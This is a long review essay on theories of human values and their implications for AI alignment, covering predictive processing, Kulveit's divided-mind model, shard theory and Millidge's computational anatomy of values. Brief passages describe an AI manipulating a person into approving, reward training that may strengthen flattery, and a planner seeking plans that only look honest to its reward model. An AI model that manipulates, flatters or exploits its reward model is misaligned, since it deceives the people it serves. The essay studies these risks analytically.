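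We have good reason to drop that claim. Many animals get far less sex than would satisfy them, and sugar was scarce where humans evolved. A predictor that was wrong so often, and always in the same direction, would normally lower its predictions. Evolution kept the set points high because animals with high set points left more descendants, not because the "predictions" were accurate.

Another reader objected that a prediction the brain cannot revise is really an intention. Yon and colleagues published essentially the same point, about direction of fit, a year later. Worley accepted much of the objection, saying that he often used "prediction" to mean "set point" and was happy to talk about set points instead. He guessed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, freely revises its predictions, while most of the rest of the brain holds set points that evolution fixed.

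This makes the theory more believable but much less distinctive, because set points don't require a Bayesian brain.

Predicting something and wanting it also affect planning differently. A traveller who predicts that her train will be on time books a tight connection and stops thinking about delays. If she only wants it to be on time, she thinks carefully about how it could be late and may take an earlier train. Demski asked why people would separate the two so carefully if both were the same thing in the brain. Worley admitted that he had no answer that satisfied him. He suggested that people notice goals through the signals that produce action, while beliefs stay internal. Demski replied that both can be close to action or far from it. A jump scare in a film, for instance, makes viewers flinch because of a belief.

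The mechanism is also a problem, because learning in a predictive hierarchy makes each prediction more accurate for the moment it concerns. Freezing one of these predictions at "I am fed" would probably leave an animal stuck with the false belief that it is fed. Demski argued that for the animal to look for food, some other part of the system has to learn which actions will reduce the frozen prediction's error later, and that part would be a reinforcement learner.

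One reader thought this went too far because a prediction can cover a stretch of time, though he wasn't sure his argument worked. Someone who hears the start of "Happy Birthday" predicts the next note and, implicitly, the next half minute, so an error now can affect a whole sequence. Active-inference models with planning avoid the problem by scoring entire plans, but that scoring is an addition to Worley's single mechanism.

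### Brain states and what they are about

A reader raised a different objection, that an AI might conclude that everyone wants heroin if it rated outcomes by the signals in people's brains. People want things to happen in the world, and very few want a particular state of their own neurons. To avoid this mistake, the AI would need to know which circumstances the signals are supposed to respond to. The reader argued that it could learn this only with the help of human behaviour, the source of evidence Worley wanted to avoid.

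The same reader mentioned desires about what one's desires should be, about how to make decisions, and about how to treat future populations. A system that learns from behaviour handles these the same way it handles a taste for good food. A system that grounds the taste for food in brain structure would need another way to handle these other desires.

Worley replied that if people object to heroin, their brains compute the objection, so a complete theory of what brains do would leave nothing out. But even with a complete recording of the brain of a woman who refuses heroin, a scientist would have to work out which signals constitute her refusal and explain why they should count for more than the signals of expected pleasure. The theory has no rule for this, since both are signals about prediction error.

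### A mind made of predicting parts

A year before Worley's essay, Jan Kulveit drew a more cautious conclusion from similar ideas in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, introduces him as a co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which studies systems made up of people and AIs. Kulveit says he has no formal training in neuroscience and trusts the research questions in his essay more than the details of his model.

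The model combines predictive processing with active inference and adds sub-systems as the source of motivation. Each sub-system tracks a variable, predicts a desirable state for it and signals an error when the variable differs from that state. The variable might be simple, like hunger, or take a lot of computation to track, like social status. The brain has limited energy and time, so all of its models are rough.

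None of these sub-systems has direct access to the world. The one that tracks social status relies on the brain's models of other people, which include beliefs about what they are thinking and what impresses them. Kulveit concludes that beliefs and motivations are almost impossible to separate. He also doubts that a person's values extend in any well-defined way to situations their models don't cover.

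Kulveit's most striking example is a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may bring the failure about because this keeps the prediction accurate. For instance, a student who is convinced he will fail an exam might fail because he doesn't revise. An AI that used inverse reinforcement learning might infer that he wanted to fail. But ordinary decision theory has a simpler explanation. If he thinks revision won't help, he has no reason to revise, however much he wants to pass. Kulveit's explanation would be needed only if the student avoided an easy pass to keep his prediction accurate.

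The model also implies that a whole person may have no utility function, even if each sub-system has one. Kulveit compares the sub-systems to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose that one part of a woman tracks her work and another tracks her rest. If they cooperated, she would work until six and then relax. Instead, each part keeps interrupting the other, and she sits at her desk until midnight, neither working nor resting. Someone who treated this as the choice of a single agent would infer that she likes sitting at her desk, even though both parts would have preferred the first arrangement.

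People sometimes behave as if they had one utility function. Kulveit expects this when a single sub-system is in charge, or when the sub-systems bargain successfully. For example, a person who trades shares for money will usually be fairly consistent, but may exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations, because different sub-systems are involved.

### Four ways to align an AI with a divided person

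If a person is made of parts that disagree, aligning an AI with that person can mean several things, of which Kulveit distinguishes four. Suppose a woman is offered a promotion that would raise her status but take up the evenings she spends with her children.

An AI could act on whatever a person would approve of, without asking them. It would then respond only to the outcome of their internal conflict and ignore the side that lost. An AI much more capable than the person might also find ways to manipulate them into approving.

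An AI could ask a person questions about her values, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the AI is uncertain about the person's reward function and tries to learn it while helping. But her answers may depend on the questions. "Do you want your colleagues to respect you?" and "Do you want to miss bedtime every night?" bring out different parts of her, so an AI could get almost any answer by choosing its questions carefully. Kulveit adds that acting on her approval is much the same as asking her questions whenever the AI's actions can influence her feedback.

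A third possibility is to align the AI with the whole system, including how her parts reach a decision. Engineers might train a large neural network on data about people until it could predict what she would want. Kulveit worries that a sufficiently detailed model of her might itself be a mind that can suffer. Giving the model more computing power could also change its values. The part that tracks status might benefit more than the part that cares about the children. Even if all the parts benefited equally, they might settle on a different compromise.

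Finally, one could define an aligned AI indirectly, as one that is trying to do what a person wants it to do. This leaves much of the problem to the AI. It might find a part of the person that consistently endorses being the part it listens to, but there might be several such parts or none. Kulveit finds it less clear for this definition than for the others how anyone could establish that a system meets it.

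He also worries that an AI that learns mainly from what people say may learn what is respectable to want rather than what they actually want, because he thinks the part of a person that does the talking spends much of its effort on following social rules and justifying what the person has already done. Many individual preferences may also be preferences for agreeing with others. In a group of five close friends, what one of them wants may depend on her mental simulations of the other four, so an AI might learn more by observing all five than by studying her alone.

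The model isn't entirely discouraging. Kulveit expects the parts to agree readily about the worst outcomes, such as dying a horrible death.

### Does the argument need predictive processing?

One critic agreed with most of Kulveit's conclusions but didn't see what predictive processing contributed to them. Ordinary expected utility theory already makes it hard to separate beliefs from values, as the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation shows. The idea that a mind has conflicting parts is also much older than predictive processing. The critic thought it would be good news if each part had its own utility function, because an AI would then only have to find a fair way to divide benefits among the parts.

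The critic also presented Kulveit with a dilemma. If predictive processing, once extended to action, predicts particular human mistakes that other theories don't, its difficulty with goals might reveal something about people. But if theorists can extend it to action in many ways, at least one of which reproduces expected-utility maximisation exactly, the difficulty is a weakness of the theory and gives no information about human values.

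Kulveit answered that his position was somewhere between the two, and said how confident he was in each part of it:

| Claim | Kulveit's credence |
|---|---|
| Predictive processing is right about perception | 0.95 |
| Active inference is a basic design principle of the brain | 0.6 |
| Limited computing resources are a key ingredient | 0.99 |
| Friston's account of where goals come from is complete | 0.1 |
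| Evolution inserts goal-directed parts, which compete inside the predictive machinery | 0.8 |

Kulveit's confidence estimates partly support the critic. He is nearly certain about the theory of perception, which doesn't involve goals, but much less certain about active inference, which would make a value a kind of prediction. He is more confident that the mind has competing parts than he is about active inference. His evidence for competing parts comes from psychotherapy, meditation and the way people sometimes work against themselves, none of which depends on prediction. He also acknowledges that some of his research questions make sense without active inference. He had a better reply on the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which leaves every decision unchanged, whereas he was describing people whose decisions may not fit any single set of preferences.

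The two also disagreed about curiosity. The critic cited Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's comparison of an agent that seeks knowledge with one that seeks accurate predictions. The first keeps trying new things forever, while the second gathers some information and then tries to remove every source of novelty, which seemed to the critic much less human. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) offers an answer that Worley lacked. It argues that active inference balances exploration against the pursuit of known rewards without any added bonus for curiosity, and expected free energy does favor actions that yield information. But this makes it harder to derive Kulveit's boldest prediction, that people will act to prove their models right even to their own detriment, because an agent that values information also has a reason to find out where its models are wrong.

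### How genes could set a prediction

If some predictions are fixed, something must fix them. A brain learns the concept of food from experience, so it is puzzling how genes, which are there before any learning, could make it care about food. Kulveit (2022) proposed that evolution could connect predictive brains to older control machinery instead of evolving a new way to specify goals. Organisms without neurons already find nutrients, avoid danger and reproduce, so the genome must have had ways of specifying goals long before brains evolved.

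Kulveit suggests that the connection runs mainly through interoception, the brain's sense of the state of the body. The older machinery determines what hunger is and produces a hunger signal. The genome then fixes the brain's prediction for that signal at "not hungry", and the brain learns that bread, restaurants and a salary help keep the prediction true. Kulveit says that this fixed variable and the circuits that develop around it are what he had earlier called a sub-system, and that Friston's term "fixed priors" means basically the same thing.

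This is the most testable of Kulveit's ideas, because a physiologist can study the hunger signal without first asking what a person chooses to eat. It works less well for other values. He thinks the genome can specify sex and love for family in the same way, but one reader replied that he couldn't see how signals from the body would make love for family easier to specify. Honesty is harder still, since no organ is known to produce a signal for it.

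### Agents made of other agents

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, generalises from the divided person to any agent made up of smaller agents, such as a company and its departments. The essay is written as a conversation with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. By this test, a company usually counts as an agent, unlike a crowd in a shopping centre.

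He thinks researchers need a mathematical theory of such systems, much as game theory provided one for conflict and cooperation, and he sets three requirements for it. First, the whole and its parts must be the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent. Second, the theory must be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects must be able to represent goals and beliefs.

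Active inference appeals to him because it expresses nearly everything as a belief and lets predictions and control run in both directions between levels. He would like a theory precise enough to define kindness. He says some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to have his different desires trust the whole. A mathematical account of the difference might help specify a fair way for values to change, in a person or in an AI. He wants mathematics because he expects words to become unreliable under heavy optimisation. A system trained to make text "less surprising" in the everyday sense may drift in how it understands that phrase, whereas a formula for the distance between two distributions stays the same.

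One reader replied that modelling a single human mind as several agents works very poorly, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Kulveit expects the first human-level AI systems, like human minds, to be reasonably well described as composites. His own criterion is whether treating the parts as agents improves predictions of what the person does, but neither he nor the reader offered data on that.

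Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, also looked for a theory of agency that works at every scale, and argued in 2025 that active inference lacks a good account of what happens when goals compete. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that one part of a man has a fixed prediction that he sleeps eight hours a night, with a precision of 1, and another part has a fixed prediction that he sleeps five hours, with a precision of 2. If the brain weights them as it weights evidence, he will sleep

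(1 × 8 + 2 × 5)/(1 + 2) = 6 hours

There is no true number of hours to find here, as there would be if the formula were combining two pieces of evidence about a temperature. The formula just gives more weight to the part with the higher precision. If the precision of the first part rose from 1 to 4, he would sleep seven hours, even though his need for sleep had not changed. The parts also can't bargain, for example by trading short nights during the week for ten hours on Sunday. A theory of competing goals would have to explain such bargains and what stops one part from exaggerating its claims.

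One reader doubted that any theory of this sort could predict the things people care about most. Natural selection might explain why ants in the same colony cooperate, since they survive or die together, but it doesn't explain how millions of unrelated people build a country.

### Reward as evidence about one's own values

In 2024, alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that people have to learn what they value and that reward is part of their evidence. On this view, people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them much as they would any other belief, whereas Worley and Kulveit treat a value itself as a prediction that evidence cannot revise.

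Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose that a man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he would value playing the cello. He expects to enjoy his first month with a probability of 0.8 if he does value it, and 0.3 if he doesn't. He enjoys the month. His new probability is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Now suppose that he considers heroin and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that taking it is something he values. He knows that the drug has a 95 per cent chance of feeling good whether he values it or not. Feeling good would therefore be no evidence that he values it, and his probability would stay at 5 per cent. An AI that reasoned this way would not infer from his pleasure that he wants the drug. This is an advantage over theories in which reward, or a fall in prediction error, is what makes something good.

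But the answer depends on the probabilities the man assumed. His enjoyment of the cello counts as evidence because he assumed that he would be more likely to enjoy it if he valued it, and his enjoyment of heroin doesn't count because he assumed the opposite. An AI would need some basis for making the same assumptions. Worley and Armstrong had both argued that nobody can learn a person's values without assuming something about what values are, and these probabilities are such an assumption.

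The proposal also has to specify what reward is evidence of. If the man's values are whatever will bring him the most reward, heroin is again a strong candidate. If they are what he would endorse on reflection, the theory avoids that result but needs an account of reflection. The proposal does fit the common experience of getting something one had wanted for years and finding that it doesn't matter much. A theory that treats values as fixed priors has more trouble explaining this, because it implies that someone who reaches a set point should be satisfied.

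### What argument can settle without experiment

Arguments like these can show that a theory explains less than it seems to. Demski pointed out, without needing data, that Worley's theory fits any set of values, and a later discovery about neurons could change that only if it also revealed the set points. Such arguments can also show what would follow if a theory were true. If people resemble Kulveit's model, then an AI that assumes each person has one utility function will misread them. That is a reason to study other methods even if the model is only plausible.

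The evidence that human brains work this way is so far mostly introspective. Worley was impressed that Buddhist psychology describes a feeling of good, bad or neutral arising immediately after every sensation, and that he had noticed something similar in meditation. Demski replied that people can report only the information that reaches the parts of the brain involved in speech, so even if every brain circuit were a small control system, there would be no reason to expect anyone to feel its signals. Worley agreed that confirming his theory would require better brain imaging.

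Kulveit's prediction that people act to prove their models right could be tested sooner. He finds some support for it in everyday life, but his critic pointed out that people have social reasons to want to be proved right, and proposed testing animals that don't live in groups. An animal would learn to push an object to a target while false feedback made it believe the object was further from the target than it was. Then the feedback would suddenly become accurate. An animal that wants the reward should carry on from where the object actually is, while one that acts to make its predictions true might first push the object back to where it had believed it was.

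The critic acknowledged that even that result would be hard to interpret. The animal might return to the old position because it had learned a reliable route from there and trusted that route more than a new one. The experiment would also test only Kulveit's version of active inference, because a version that reproduces expected-utility maximisation predicts that the animal will continue towards the target.

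## Architectural theory: the computational anatomy of human values

Kulveit could explain hunger by a signal from the body, but no known organ produces such a signal for honesty. A theory of human values has to explain how people come to care about the many things that exist for them only as ideas. In April 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, tried to explain this by working out what each part of the brain learns and how the parts interact. He called this the computational anatomy of human values. One earlier proposal had looked for values in learned concepts, and another in emotions that humans share with other mammals.

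### Concepts that carry feelings

Sotala sees values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function in these concepts as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with each one.

He finds support for this kind of grouping in a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, its internal representations of screens with similar value were close together, even when the screens looked quite different, while those of screens that looked alike but differed in value were further apart. This shows that a learner can organise its concepts by value. However, the program learned only from its score, and a brain that also learns by predicting what it will see and hear might organise its concepts differently.

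Affect does behave like a value function in some ways. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but rats short of salt both want it and like it, and the wanting begins before they have tasted salt in that state. Bad feelings can also spread backwards from an event to whatever leads up to it. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner does the same. If seeing a snake is worth −10, each step back in time multiplies the value by 0.9, and each step leads for certain to the next, then

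value of going to the zoo = 0.9 × (−10) = −9

value of being invited = 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1

The brain has partly separate processes for wanting and liking, and Sotala bases his definition mainly on liking. He reasons that wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion than a value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

An AI built on his theory would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. Sotala thinks such an AI could cope with new situations better than one that only records preferences. For example, American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A record of landowners' preferences before aeroplanes would include control to an unlimited height.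 An AI would need to know why they wanted that control to see that they would lose little if aircraft passed far overhead.

Sotala says his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. He can describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but this doesn't explain why the addict takes the drug anyway.

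### Seven emotional systems

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) start from much older parts of the brain. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part they draw on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The care system makes animals tender towards their young, and the panic system makes a young animal distressed when its mother leaves. Most of the circuits for these seven systems lie below the cortex.

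Sarma and Hay want to use these systems as a starting assumption for value learning. They imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family cat is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A robot that expected people to form attachments to animals would need less evidence to avoid this mistake. Suppose a robot sees a child stroking the cat, which is four times as likely if the cat is a companion as if it is food. If the robot started with even odds, it would now assign a probability of 0.80 to the cat being a companion. A robot that started at 0.90 would now assign 0.97, and the first would need three such observations in total to become as confident.

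Sarma and Hay also hope that shared emotions will make some conflicts between cultures easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food for the spices and another wants Italian for the noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. They think a sufficiently capable AI might find similar solutions to much larger disputes. But shared values can also cause conflict. Two stags, for example, fight over the same females because they have the same emotional systems.

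As a test, Sarma and Hay suggest inferring goals from videos of people and of other mammals and comparing the results, but they have not done this. Their theory also leaves largely unexplained how culture and cognition turn care or fear into a value such as honesty, which Millidge tries to explain.

### Four parts and what they learn

Millidge warns that he is speculating well ahead of the science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects. He still believes his central claim and thinks his picture of what the brain's systems do is broadly right, although neuroscientists disagree about the biological details.

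The largest part in Millidge's account is the cortex, which builds a world model. It learns mainly by predicting its own input, perhaps through predictive coding, without being given the right answers. A child who hears enough speech learns which words go together and, in the process, what people mean by them. Millidge compares the language areas of the cortex to large language models, which learn by predicting text. The hippocampus, which stores or retrieves memories of particular events, adds the person's own history to the model.

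The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn from reward. Millidge treats them as a model-free reinforcement learner, which repeats actions that were rewarded before without working out their consequences. For example, such a learner reaches for the biscuit tin because doing so has led to biscuits. Dopamine carries the reward prediction errors that train this learner.

Planning happens in the prefrontal cortex. Millidge thinks that people learn to plan through reinforcement and that evolution supplied no planning algorithm. He compares the prefrontal cortex to a controller that learns how to prompt a language model. The language model might fail at a long addition in one go, but the controller can learn to have it add one column at a time and write down what to carry. This kind of planning is slow in humans, so even chess experts rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns.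 Millidge says he is least sure about exactly how the prefrontal cortex works.

Millidge adds a route from the cortex back to the areas that produce dopamine. These areas respond to food and pain, but they also receive signals about the cortex's interpretation of the situation. This lets the cortex correct mistakes made by older, simpler circuits. For example, a photograph of a snake may trigger alarm, which the cortex can cancel because the snake isn't real. Millidge proposes that the same route lets a concept act as a reward. Someone who recognises her own action as honest can get a small reward from the recognition alone, which makes her more likely to act that way again.

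Suppose a shopper gets ten pounds too much in change. Her cortex recognises the mistake. Her basal ganglia favour pocketing the money, since money has led to good things. Her prefrontal cortex simulates what would happen if she told the cashier, and her cortex classes that as honest and adds a reward for it. Her choice depends on how strong each influence is.

In Millidge's account, concepts come from prediction and most of the motivation comes from reward. He therefore doesn't need a fixed prior for honesty, and he avoids the problem Yon and colleagues raised about one prediction serving as both belief and desire.

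### Why comfort leaves room for culture

Primary rewards are the ones evolution built in, such as food, warmth and relief from pain. Millidge argues that they are strong when a basic need is unmet but sparse once it is met, as it is nearly all the time for most people in rich countries. Primary rewards therefore give these people little guidance in deciding what to do each day.

He gives no equation for this, but a simple sum shows the idea:

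score of an action = primary reward + reward from concepts

Suppose a man finds a wallet with fifty pounds in it, and returning it is worth 3 to him because it would be honest. If he has just had lunch, the money might be worth 1, so he returns the wallet. If he hasn't eaten for two days, the money might be worth 10, so he keeps the wallet. He values honesty equally in both cases. Millidge thinks this is why cultural roles have so much power over comfortable people and tend to collapse when they threaten basic needs.

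Concepts can also guide action without going through the reward system. A person can assume that she will do what she should do in a situation, and let her world model fill in the rest. In the notation of Bayes' rule, she draws her plan from

p(plan | situation, "I do what I should")

A guest at his first funeral can behave quite appropriately because he has a rough idea of how people act at funerals. He wears dark clothes and speaks quietly, although nobody has ever rewarded him for it. Millidge thinks most deliberate human planning works like this. People can also imagine a plan one step at a time, but this is slow and they easily lose track.

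Millidge's account comes closest to active inference here, because a prediction about how people behave serves as a goal. But the guest's prediction is an ordinary learned one, and he would revise it if he moved to a country where mourners wear white. He learned it mostly from what other people say and do, which is why Millidge concludes that people with few unmet needs take most of their goals from their culture.

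### How a child comes to value honesty

Millidge locates values in three places. The first is the concepts in the world model. A person can understand a concept such as chastity without caring about it. The second is a reward model, a learned estimate of how good or bad each concept is. The third is habits of thought in the prefrontal cortex, which make people act on their values reliably. One of these can change without the others. For example, a man who grew up believing that it is wrong to waste food may drop the belief and still be unable to leave anything on his plate.

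He describes the formation of values in five steps. Here is how they might go for honesty in a girl called Ruth.

1. Reward trains separate habits. At four, Ruth tells her grandmother that she broke a cup and gets a hug. She tells her brother that she hasn't seen his chocolate and gets to eat it. She now tends to own up to her grandmother and lie to her brother, and she has no general policy about truth.
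2. She learns the concept from other people. Her parents tell her not to fib, children at school call each other liars, and characters in stories get into trouble for lying. To predict what people will say next, her world model needs something that these cases have in common.
3. The concept becomes prominent. People talk about honesty constantly and use it to judge each other, so it comes to mind easily and has many connections to other concepts, such as trust and friendship.
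4. Her reward system attaches value to it. "Honest" keeps turning up with words like "good", which already have pleasant associations, and adults praise her for telling the truth. Her reward model now gives a high score to anything she recognises as honest, including things that nobody has ever praised her for.
5. Habits form around the concept. At thirty, filling in an expenses claim, Ruth leaves out a private taxi ride without seriously considering whether she could get away with including it.

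Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step. Millidge says that a prominent concept is easy to connect to reward, but prominence can't explain why most people give some prominent concepts a positive value and others, such as cruelty, a negative one. He explains the difference by praise and by which words tend to appear together. But praise can teach Ruth only if she already likes approval, and "good" must have got its pleasant associations from somewhere. Both explanations seem to require innate social rewards, which play a fairly small part in the rest of his account.

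The steps would also work for other values. A boy in a society of blood feuds could learn to value revenge in the same way. Millidge accepts this, since he wants to describe how people acquire values and makes no claim about which ones are right.

### Why values conflict and change

Millidge's account easily explains why a person's values can contradict each other, because it doesn't require them to be consistent. For example, if a friend asks about an awful haircut, someone who values both honesty and kindness may answer differently depending on which concept comes to mind first. People also act against their values when the basal ganglia favour an old temptation, or when a habit of thought persists after they have given up the belief behind it. They can be unsure what they want from life because their culture offers many ideas about it, some of them conflicting.

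Millidge concludes from this that the brain contains no fixed utility function to maximise. One reader objected that company founders and professional athletes pursue goals with great force. Millidge replied that people do pursue goals, but mostly with learned shortcuts that approximate a search for the best option. He thinks even the most driven person is closer to the average human than to a true utility maximiser.

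His explanation of how values change depends on the relative positions of concepts. He treats the world model as roughly a linear space, in which each concept is a point and related concepts are close together. Language models work partly like this. In a famous early example, researchers took the point for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and arrived near "queen". A reward model that gives nearby points similar scores will pass value from one concept to its neighbours.

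Suppose a man is keen on cycle lanes and has hardly thought about nuclear power. In a two-dimensional space, cycle lanes are at (0.8, 0.2) and closing nuclear plants is at (0.1, 0.9). His reward model scores a concept by its first coordinate, so he values cycle lanes at 0.8 and closing nuclear plants at 0.1. He then joins a local group whose members talk about both causes all the time. His world model learns that the two go together and moves closing nuclear plants halfway towards cycle lanes, to (0.45, 0.55). He now values closing nuclear plants at 0.45, although he has heard no argument for it and received no reward.

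Millidge thinks this is how most propaganda works, and why people's opinions on unrelated political issues tend to be correlated. He doesn't think people could stop doing it, because nobody has enough direct experience to evaluate every concept separately, so they have to generalise from similar ones.

The explanation is plausible, but Millidge also says that people ignore or discount sources they distrust. The account can therefore explain any outcome for the man in the cycling group, citing association if he changes his mind about nuclear power and distrust if he doesn't. A good test would measure how similar the two causes seem to him and how much he trusts the group before measuring what he thinks of nuclear power.

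Millidge compares moral philosophers to linguists who look for a grammar that covers every quirk of a language, and says the philosophers' search for one coherent system is doomed because no such system exists. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought this went too far and would say only that there is no particular reason to expect the search to succeed. Millidge agreed that success is possible but thinks it very unlikely.

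### Shards, and a brain in two parts

Millidge took many of his ideas from Byrnes and from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, describes shard theory as a perspective focused on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are involved.

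According to the Alignment Forum's *shard theory* entry, shards in a large network might be sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other. This could explain why people fail to do what they think best, and why moral reflection sometimes changes their values. Kulveit also describes a divided mind, but one whose parts get their goals from evolution, whereas shards form through reward during a person's life.

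*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific work on learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular signal. However, it leaves out top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to the context where they began. A possible example is a teenager who reads about factory farming and stops eating meat everywhere, applying a general idea to meals she has enjoyed for years. Millidge's account explains this case better because it includes a world model that can change what she values without any new reward.

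Millidge complains that shard theory overemphasises behaviour, when the important shards are habits of thought. The disagreement may be smaller than he suggests, because in CHAI's example reward already strengthens thoughts.

Byrnes, a critic of the free-energy principle, divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex and basal ganglia, acquires nearly all its knowledge during life. The steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives that evolution built in. It doesn't understand abstract ideas, but parts of the learning system learn to predict how it will react, so the thought of lying to a friend can feel bad before anything has happened.

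| | What prediction contributes | What reward contributes | Where values are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | A world model that recognises contexts | Strengthens the thoughts that came before it and so forms shards | In the shards |
| Byrnes | A world model with abstract concepts | Innate drives, including social ones, decide which thoughts feel good | In learned desires that the drives have shaped |
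| Millidge | Value concepts, mostly from culture, and some plans | Attaches value to concepts and trains habits of thought | In concepts, a reward model and habits of thought |

Byrnes and Millidge agree about more than this suggests. Byrnes says that his wish to act with integrity probably began with social drives and the situations he happened to be in, but he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is sure nobody would catch him acting otherwise. His case is very similar to Ruth's and shows how a value can outlast the rewards that produced it.

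Byrnes and Millidge disagree mainly about what alignment researchers should study. Byrnes studies the innate drives, while Millidge thinks the values people want in an AI are concepts they learn through language. Much of this disagreement stems from the kind of AI they each expect. Byrnes assumes that language models will stop improving before they become dangerous, and that later systems will rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which will continue while the systems are in use. He said that if he shared what he took to be Millidge's expectations, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus. Millidge also expects reinforcement learning to matter, but thinks it will build on a world model that already contains human concepts.

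They may also mean different things by "values". Innate drives have to explain much of what a person wants, but language and culture matter more to what she would call her deepest values.

### The objection from status

Kulveit welcomed Millidge's project but rejected his main conclusion. He argued that evolution had to make people reproduce as well as eat, so it probably gave them drives such as the pursuit of social status. Unlike hunger, these drives persist in people who are well fed. A well-paid lawyer may still lie awake because a colleague became a partner before she did. If Kulveit is right, comfortable people still have plenty of primary reward to pursue, which leaves culture less room to shape their values than Millidge thinks. Byrnes made much the same point, and said that impressing one's friends belongs in the same category as eating when hungry.

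Millidge agreed that status is a primary reward, but argued that people pursue it through whatever their society admires, so the same drive might make one person a monk and another a banker. This keeps a large role for culture but changes the theory. In the original version, culture takes over because primary rewards are sparse, whereas in the reply a strong primary reward is always active and culture only determines how people satisfy it. If a monastery stopped respecting piety, the original version predicts that a monk would keep praying, because his values are mostly concepts he has absorbed. The reply predicts that he would gradually lose interest, because he was praying for respect.

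Kulveit also doubted that a world model can be neutral about goals, since reward influences what it learns. Another reader gave the example of babies, who stare at faces long before they have any practical use for them. Millidge accepted that attention affects what people learn, but thought that it mostly speeds up learning and that a system without attentional biases would still discover faces given enough data. This is more plausible for faces, which are directly visible, than for moral concepts. A third reader noted that humans seem to have innate tendencies to look for social rules and to punish people who break them. Millidge agreed, and added that the rules themselves are learned.

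Byrnes questioned the emphasis on language because a word can have two meanings, only one of which a person values, and because some people have values they can't put into words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language helps to shape. This broader claim is more believable, but it weakens the case for learning human values from text, because some of these concepts may rarely appear there.

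Kulveit had argued in 2018 that the part of a person that talks is largely occupied with social rules. He now also worried that the values people put into words may just be the ones that spread well. A slogan can be popular because it is easy to repeat or because it prompts its followers to recruit others. An AI that learned values from books and websites could end up serving successful ideas instead of the people who hold them. Millidge was not sure this is always bad, because an ideal can only motivate people by drawing on some deeper motive. He also saw an advantage in text, since people write down better values than they live by, and an AI could learn the written ones. Kulveit, however, questions whether people's stated values are better than their other ones.

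### Three problems for alignment

If Millidge is right, an AI that learns to predict human text should acquire human value concepts for the same reason Ruth did. He derives three problems from this.

The AI needs concepts close to human ones. Millidge considered this the easiest of the three, because concepts should improve as models get larger and learn from more human writing. He thought that GPT-4, then a few weeks old, already had a sophisticated knowledge of human values. One reader was less sure that this would continue, since a more powerful model might predict people well using concepts that nobody could understand. Millidge thought this unlikely, because people constantly discuss their own concepts in the text the model learns from. Developers could also choose that text carefully.

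Making the AI pursue those concepts is harder. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then reward it for responses that people approve of. Suppose they reward an answer that is honest and polite and agrees with the user. The training may strengthen honesty, politeness or flattery, and developers can't tell which from the reward alone. Millidge was most uncertain about this problem, and researchers have since tested it on language models. He hoped the problem would become easier as concepts became clearer, and that people could tell a model in words why it had received a reward.

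He had some early evidence, mostly from ChatGPT's politics. ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted anyone had trained it on that specific case, so he inferred that it had learned a general association and extended it. This is evidence that reward can generalise along learned concepts, but he hadn't seen the training data. It also isn't very reassuring, because he thinks this kind of association makes people vulnerable to propaganda.

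Finally, the AI's values have to withstand pressure, both from people who use clever prompts or persuasive philosophy to change what it does and from its own planning. If its reward model mistakenly gives a strange plan a high score, a good planner will tend to find that plan. A child with a slightly faulty idea of honesty does little harm with it, partly because she can't search through millions of actions for the ones that only look honest.

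More speculatively, Millidge adds that an AI able to improve itself would need values that survive its own reflection, and he doubts that even human values would. In his discussion with Kulveit, he said that methods based on his account would suit only near-term systems, not ones that rapidly redesign themselves.

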